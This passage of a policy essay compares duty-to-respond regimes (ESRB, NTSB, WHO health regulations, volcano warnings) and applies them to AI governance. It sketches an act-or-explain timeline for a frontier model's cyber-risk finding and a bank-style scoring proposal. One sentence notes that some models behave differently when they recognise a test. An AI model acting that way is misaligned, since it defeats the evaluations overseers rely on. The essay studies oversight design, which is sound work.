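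The 90-day rule also does not help before an investigator has made a recommendation. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then searched existing records and found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other, and less than 400 feet apart vertically, more than 15,000 times since October 2021. In 85 cases they had been much closer. The government already held these data, but nobody had to decide what they meant. On 11 March the board urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the transportation secretary accepted the same day.

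### A duty to tell in public health

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government to confirm the report, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's director-general consults a committee of experts before deciding whether to declare an emergency, and can recommend measures that governments do not have to follow.

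The regulations require governments to explain themselves to WHO when they do more than it advises. A country that seriously disrupts international travel or trade must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its scientific reasons. The regulations don't require a country to explain why it did nothing about a declared emergency.

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China found a public notice from health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January and received it on 3 January. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the new virus was spreading from person to person. WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree whether this was an international emergency. The director-general declared one on 30 January, when WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. By 11 March, when he first described the outbreak as a pandemic,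 there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries.

WHO's member states asked for an outside review, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reported in May 2021. The panel thought that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did. It was more critical of what followed the declaration, when most governments waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. It recommended that WHO be free to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to declare emergencies as a precaution.

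In early 2020, governments had the power to act on COVID-19 and had received the highest international alarm then available, but they had no duty to decide on a response. This makes it the closest parallel to AI among these cases. Taiwan, which is not a WHO member, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The national command centre it had set up after the 2003 SARS epidemic may explain its speed, but so may the memory of that epidemic. The United States responded slowly, although it also had well-developed plans and designated offices, and an international index had ranked it the best-prepared country only months before.

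Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to designate an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. WHO's recommendations remain voluntary.

### Nevado del Ruiz

After months of unrest at Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes, an explosion on 11 September 1985 sent a mudflow about 27 kilometres down one of its valleys. By early October geologists had produced a hazard map that showed Armero, a town of about 29,000 people more than 70 kilometres from the crater, in the path of future mudflows. A mudflow had buried the same ground in 1845. Some officials and business people thought the map was alarmist.

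Ash fell on Armero on the afternoon of 13 November. Local messages told people to stay calm, while emergency officials in the provincial capital discussed what to do. The main eruption began shortly after nine that evening and melted part of the volcano's ice. The resulting mudflow reached Armero about two and a half hours later. About 23,000 people died, most of them in the town, although many could have reached higher ground on foot.

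Barry Voight, an American geologist, reconstructed these events in a 1990 article. He blamed "cumulative human error" and concluded that the authorities had not wanted to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. National, provincial and local officials had all heard about the danger and together could have moved people out, but nobody had a deadline for deciding. The scientists had poor instruments and could not tell the officials when the volcano would erupt, and a storm hid the summit that night. Even if officials had been forced to decide in October, they might have chosen to wait.

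At Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, scientists used a scale of five alert levels, each indicating how soon a large eruption might come. Officials widened the evacuation zone as the level rose, and tens of thousands of people had left before the main eruption on 15 June. American and Philippine scientists later estimated that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives. The scale probably helped, because officials did not have to work out what a scientific report meant for them. But Pinatubo also gave clearer signs than Ruiz had, and the scientists had shown officials a film about volcanic hazards that included the destruction of Armero.

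Disasters sometimes lead countries to accept duties they did not have before. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months countries had negotiated treaties on early notification and assistance. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared such episodes, attributes this speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had experts and legal drafters and included the Soviet Union as a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. The newsletter picked well-documented cases, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to a treaty. The Chernobyl notification treaty requires a country to tell others about an accident but leaves the response to them.

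### What the comparison cannot show

| System | Who must be told | Who can act | Duty to respond | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB recommendations | The recipient, the Parliament and the Council | The recipient, within its own powers | Act or justify inaction, by a date in the recommendation | High grades, many for explained inaction |
| NTSB recommendations | The transportation secretary | The FAA and other agencies | Written answer within 90 days, with reasons for refusal | About four in five adopted across all recipients, some after many years |
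| Health emergencies | WHO, within 24 hours | Governments | None for a government that does nothing | Most governments waited in February 2020 |
| Nevado del Ruiz | No fixed rule | National, provincial and local officials | No date | No timely evacuation; about 23,000 deaths |

Responses are better in the first two rows, where the duty to respond is stronger, but these systems also differ in many other ways. A financial supervisor has months to answer a letter, whereas Armero had hours. Aviation regulators oversee an industry that loses customers after every crash. No country has run the same system both with and without a duty to respond.

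These fields also have long accident records and agreed measures. Investigators can compare a crash with thousands of earlier flights, and officials can count infections or measure a bank's capital. American agencies have not yet agreed on a scale for the severity of AI incidents. Developers replace their models every few months, so a remedy for one may not suit the next. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas a volcano does not respond to being monitored. A rule that works for aircraft could well lead to confident but mistaken decisions about AI.

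### An AI example

Suppose a developer finds that its new model may have reached the highest cyber-risk level in its own policy, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. An act-or-explain rule modelled on the ESRB and the NTSB might work like this, though the offices and the dates are only one possible choice:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer concludes that it cannot rule out the highest level |
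| 1 | It reports to CAISSI, the federal testing centre, and to the commerce secretary |
| 8 | CAISSI, having tested the model and its safeguards, sends the secretary a recommendation |
| 15 | The secretary adopts the recommendation, adopts part of it or refuses, and publishes the answer |
| 22 | CAISSI publishes its opinion of the secretary's reasons |

CAISI might recommend that only vetted security teams get access to the model's full hacking abilities, and that an outside group test the safeguards before anyone else gets access. The commerce secretary would need new authority from Congress to enforce this on American users or on the developer's internal use. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be evaluating the secretary it reports to. Congress would have to make it independent, as it did with the NTSB.

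For Astra, the deadline's start date would have mattered more than its length. If the clock had started on 7 August, when OpenAI first said it could not rule out the highest level, the secretary's answer would have been due on 22 August, 12 days before the company began giving selected customers access. If it had started on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the level, the answer would have been due 13 days after access began. A rule could also bar the developer from widening access until the secretary answers.

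A published refusal would need to contain:

- the recommendation and the date the secretary received it
- the tests the secretary relied on, who ran them and how much access they had
- the reason for refusing each part
- what the developer will do instead, and who will check
- what evidence would change the decision, and the date of the next review
- the name of the official who made it

The secretary might, for example, refuse to limit the model to vetted teams because a competitor's product can already find the same flaws, and because hospitals need help repairing their software before criminals attack it. A reader could test the first reason by comparing the two products. If the secretary wrote only that the developer's safeguards were satisfactory, CAISI could rate the explanation insufficient. The public version would leave out details that would help an attacker, but the relevant committees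 of Congress would see them.

### A proposal based on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes borrowing more from finance than the duty to reply. Since 2008, regulators have required banks that take bigger risks to hold more capital to absorb losses, and have watched for dangers that build up across many banks at once. Mehta would do something similar for AI systems that developers use internally. Developers, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, thefts and flaws in a model's training to a government clearinghouse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports and the testing centre would assess them. Groups of specialists, each responsible for one kind of danger, would respond according to plans they had agreed in advance.

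Each model would also get scores that decide how strict its safeguards must be. The first estimates how much damage it could do:

effective compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. A compares the model's autonomy with that of the most autonomous systems, and R compares its reach with that of the most widely used systems. Both run from 0 to 1. A model with A = 0.5 and R = 0.4 scores 0.2 × C. If the developer connects it to enough other systems to raise R to 0.8, the score doubles and stricter controls apply, although the model itself is unchanged. A powerful model in an isolated test environment would otherwise score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum value for R, and the Hugging Face breach shows why that is needed.

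The second score counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2. For equally independent testers, 300 hours with full access would count for more than 1,000 hours through the public interface. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

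The scores lead directly to controls such as network isolation or slower deployment, so the proposal depends less on an official's willingness to act than an act-or-explain rule does. The exception is a plan to tighten controls across the industry when AI is advancing unusually fast. An index would signal the need, and the clearinghouse would have to respond publicly but could decide against tightening. European authorities already set a comparable extra capital requirement for banks during credit booms. A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024) reports that all of them fully or largely complied with the ESRB's guidance on setting it. This shows that authorities will follow such a procedure, but not that the procedure prevents crises.

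Mehta acknowledges the system's weaknesses. Banks have manipulated their risk estimates to reduce the capital they are required to hold, and AI companies would have similar reasons to manipulate their scores. AI has no balance sheet to audit and no market price that reflects danger, and if the buffers fail, no central bank can step in. The scores might therefore look more rigorous than they are and give false assurance. Nobody has tried the system yet, and Mehta suggests starting with exercises.

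### Objections to a single decision-maker

An office whose job is to respond to warnings may overreact. In 1976, French officials evacuated about 70,000 people from the slopes of La Soufrière in Guadeloupe for several months, but the large eruption that some scientists feared never came. An AI office might similarly withdraw a valuable model from hospitals and businesses because of an ambiguous test. But a duty to decide does not require drastic action. The FAA met its duty when it refused to require child seats and argued that requiring them would lead to more deaths. At Pinatubo, officials evacuated people in stages as the evidence grew, and an AI office could restrict access in stages too. As with military warnings, the failures are better studied, so these cases don't show whether overreaction or neglect is more common.

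The company could also come to dominate the office that supervises it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a worrying example. After one of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. Congressional investigators later criticised the FAA for leaving so much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. The agency had the warning and the power to act, so designating a decision-maker doesn't guarantee an adequate response.

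Aviation partly addresses this problem with an independent investigator, which can criticise the regulator publicly and does not approve products itself. Mehta also suggests a waiting period before officials can take jobs at AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and government experts who can check companies' claims themselves. Hiring such experts is especially hard in AI, because companies pay people who understand frontier models far more than governments do.

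Mehta warns that officials in a powerful office could use safety reports to spy on developers, force them to help intelligence services or punish those that fall out of political favour. The ESRB and the NTSB avoid much of this danger because they only make recommendations and other bodies hold the power to act. The case for redundancy led to a similar division, in which several offices check the evidence and one decides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing regulators could deal with many of the harms that incident reports reveal, so new powers may be necessary only where a review finds a gap.

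If an office needs the power to stop a model at once, aviation offers a useful safeguard. When the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's licence with immediate effect, the holder can ask the NTSB to review whether the emergency is real, and the board has five days to rule. Anthropic had no such quick appeal against the June directive, so an office whose orders could be appealed this way would have less arbitrary power than the government has already used.

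The European record most supports the fourth objection, that an office may learn to explain rather than act. Since a good explanation scores as highly as full compliance, an authority could in principle earn perfect grades for years without acting. The 27 authorities that exchanged no information about bank branches may have had good reasons, but their grades do not distinguish a sensible decision from a well-written excuse. An AI rule could reduce this problem by requiring separate published totals for actions and explanations, and by making each explanation expire after a few months so that the office has to review the evidence again.

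The NTSB is stricter, because it judges a response against its original recommendation. A refusal normally counts as unacceptable unless the recipient persuades the board that the recommendation was mistaken. But neither the board nor the ESRB can do much more than publish its disagreement. A rule for AI could go further by keeping a restriction on a model in place until the decision-maker gives reasons that the independent assessor accepts. This would give the assessor a veto over the model's release, so the assessor would need its own deadline, and its decisions would need to be subject to court review.
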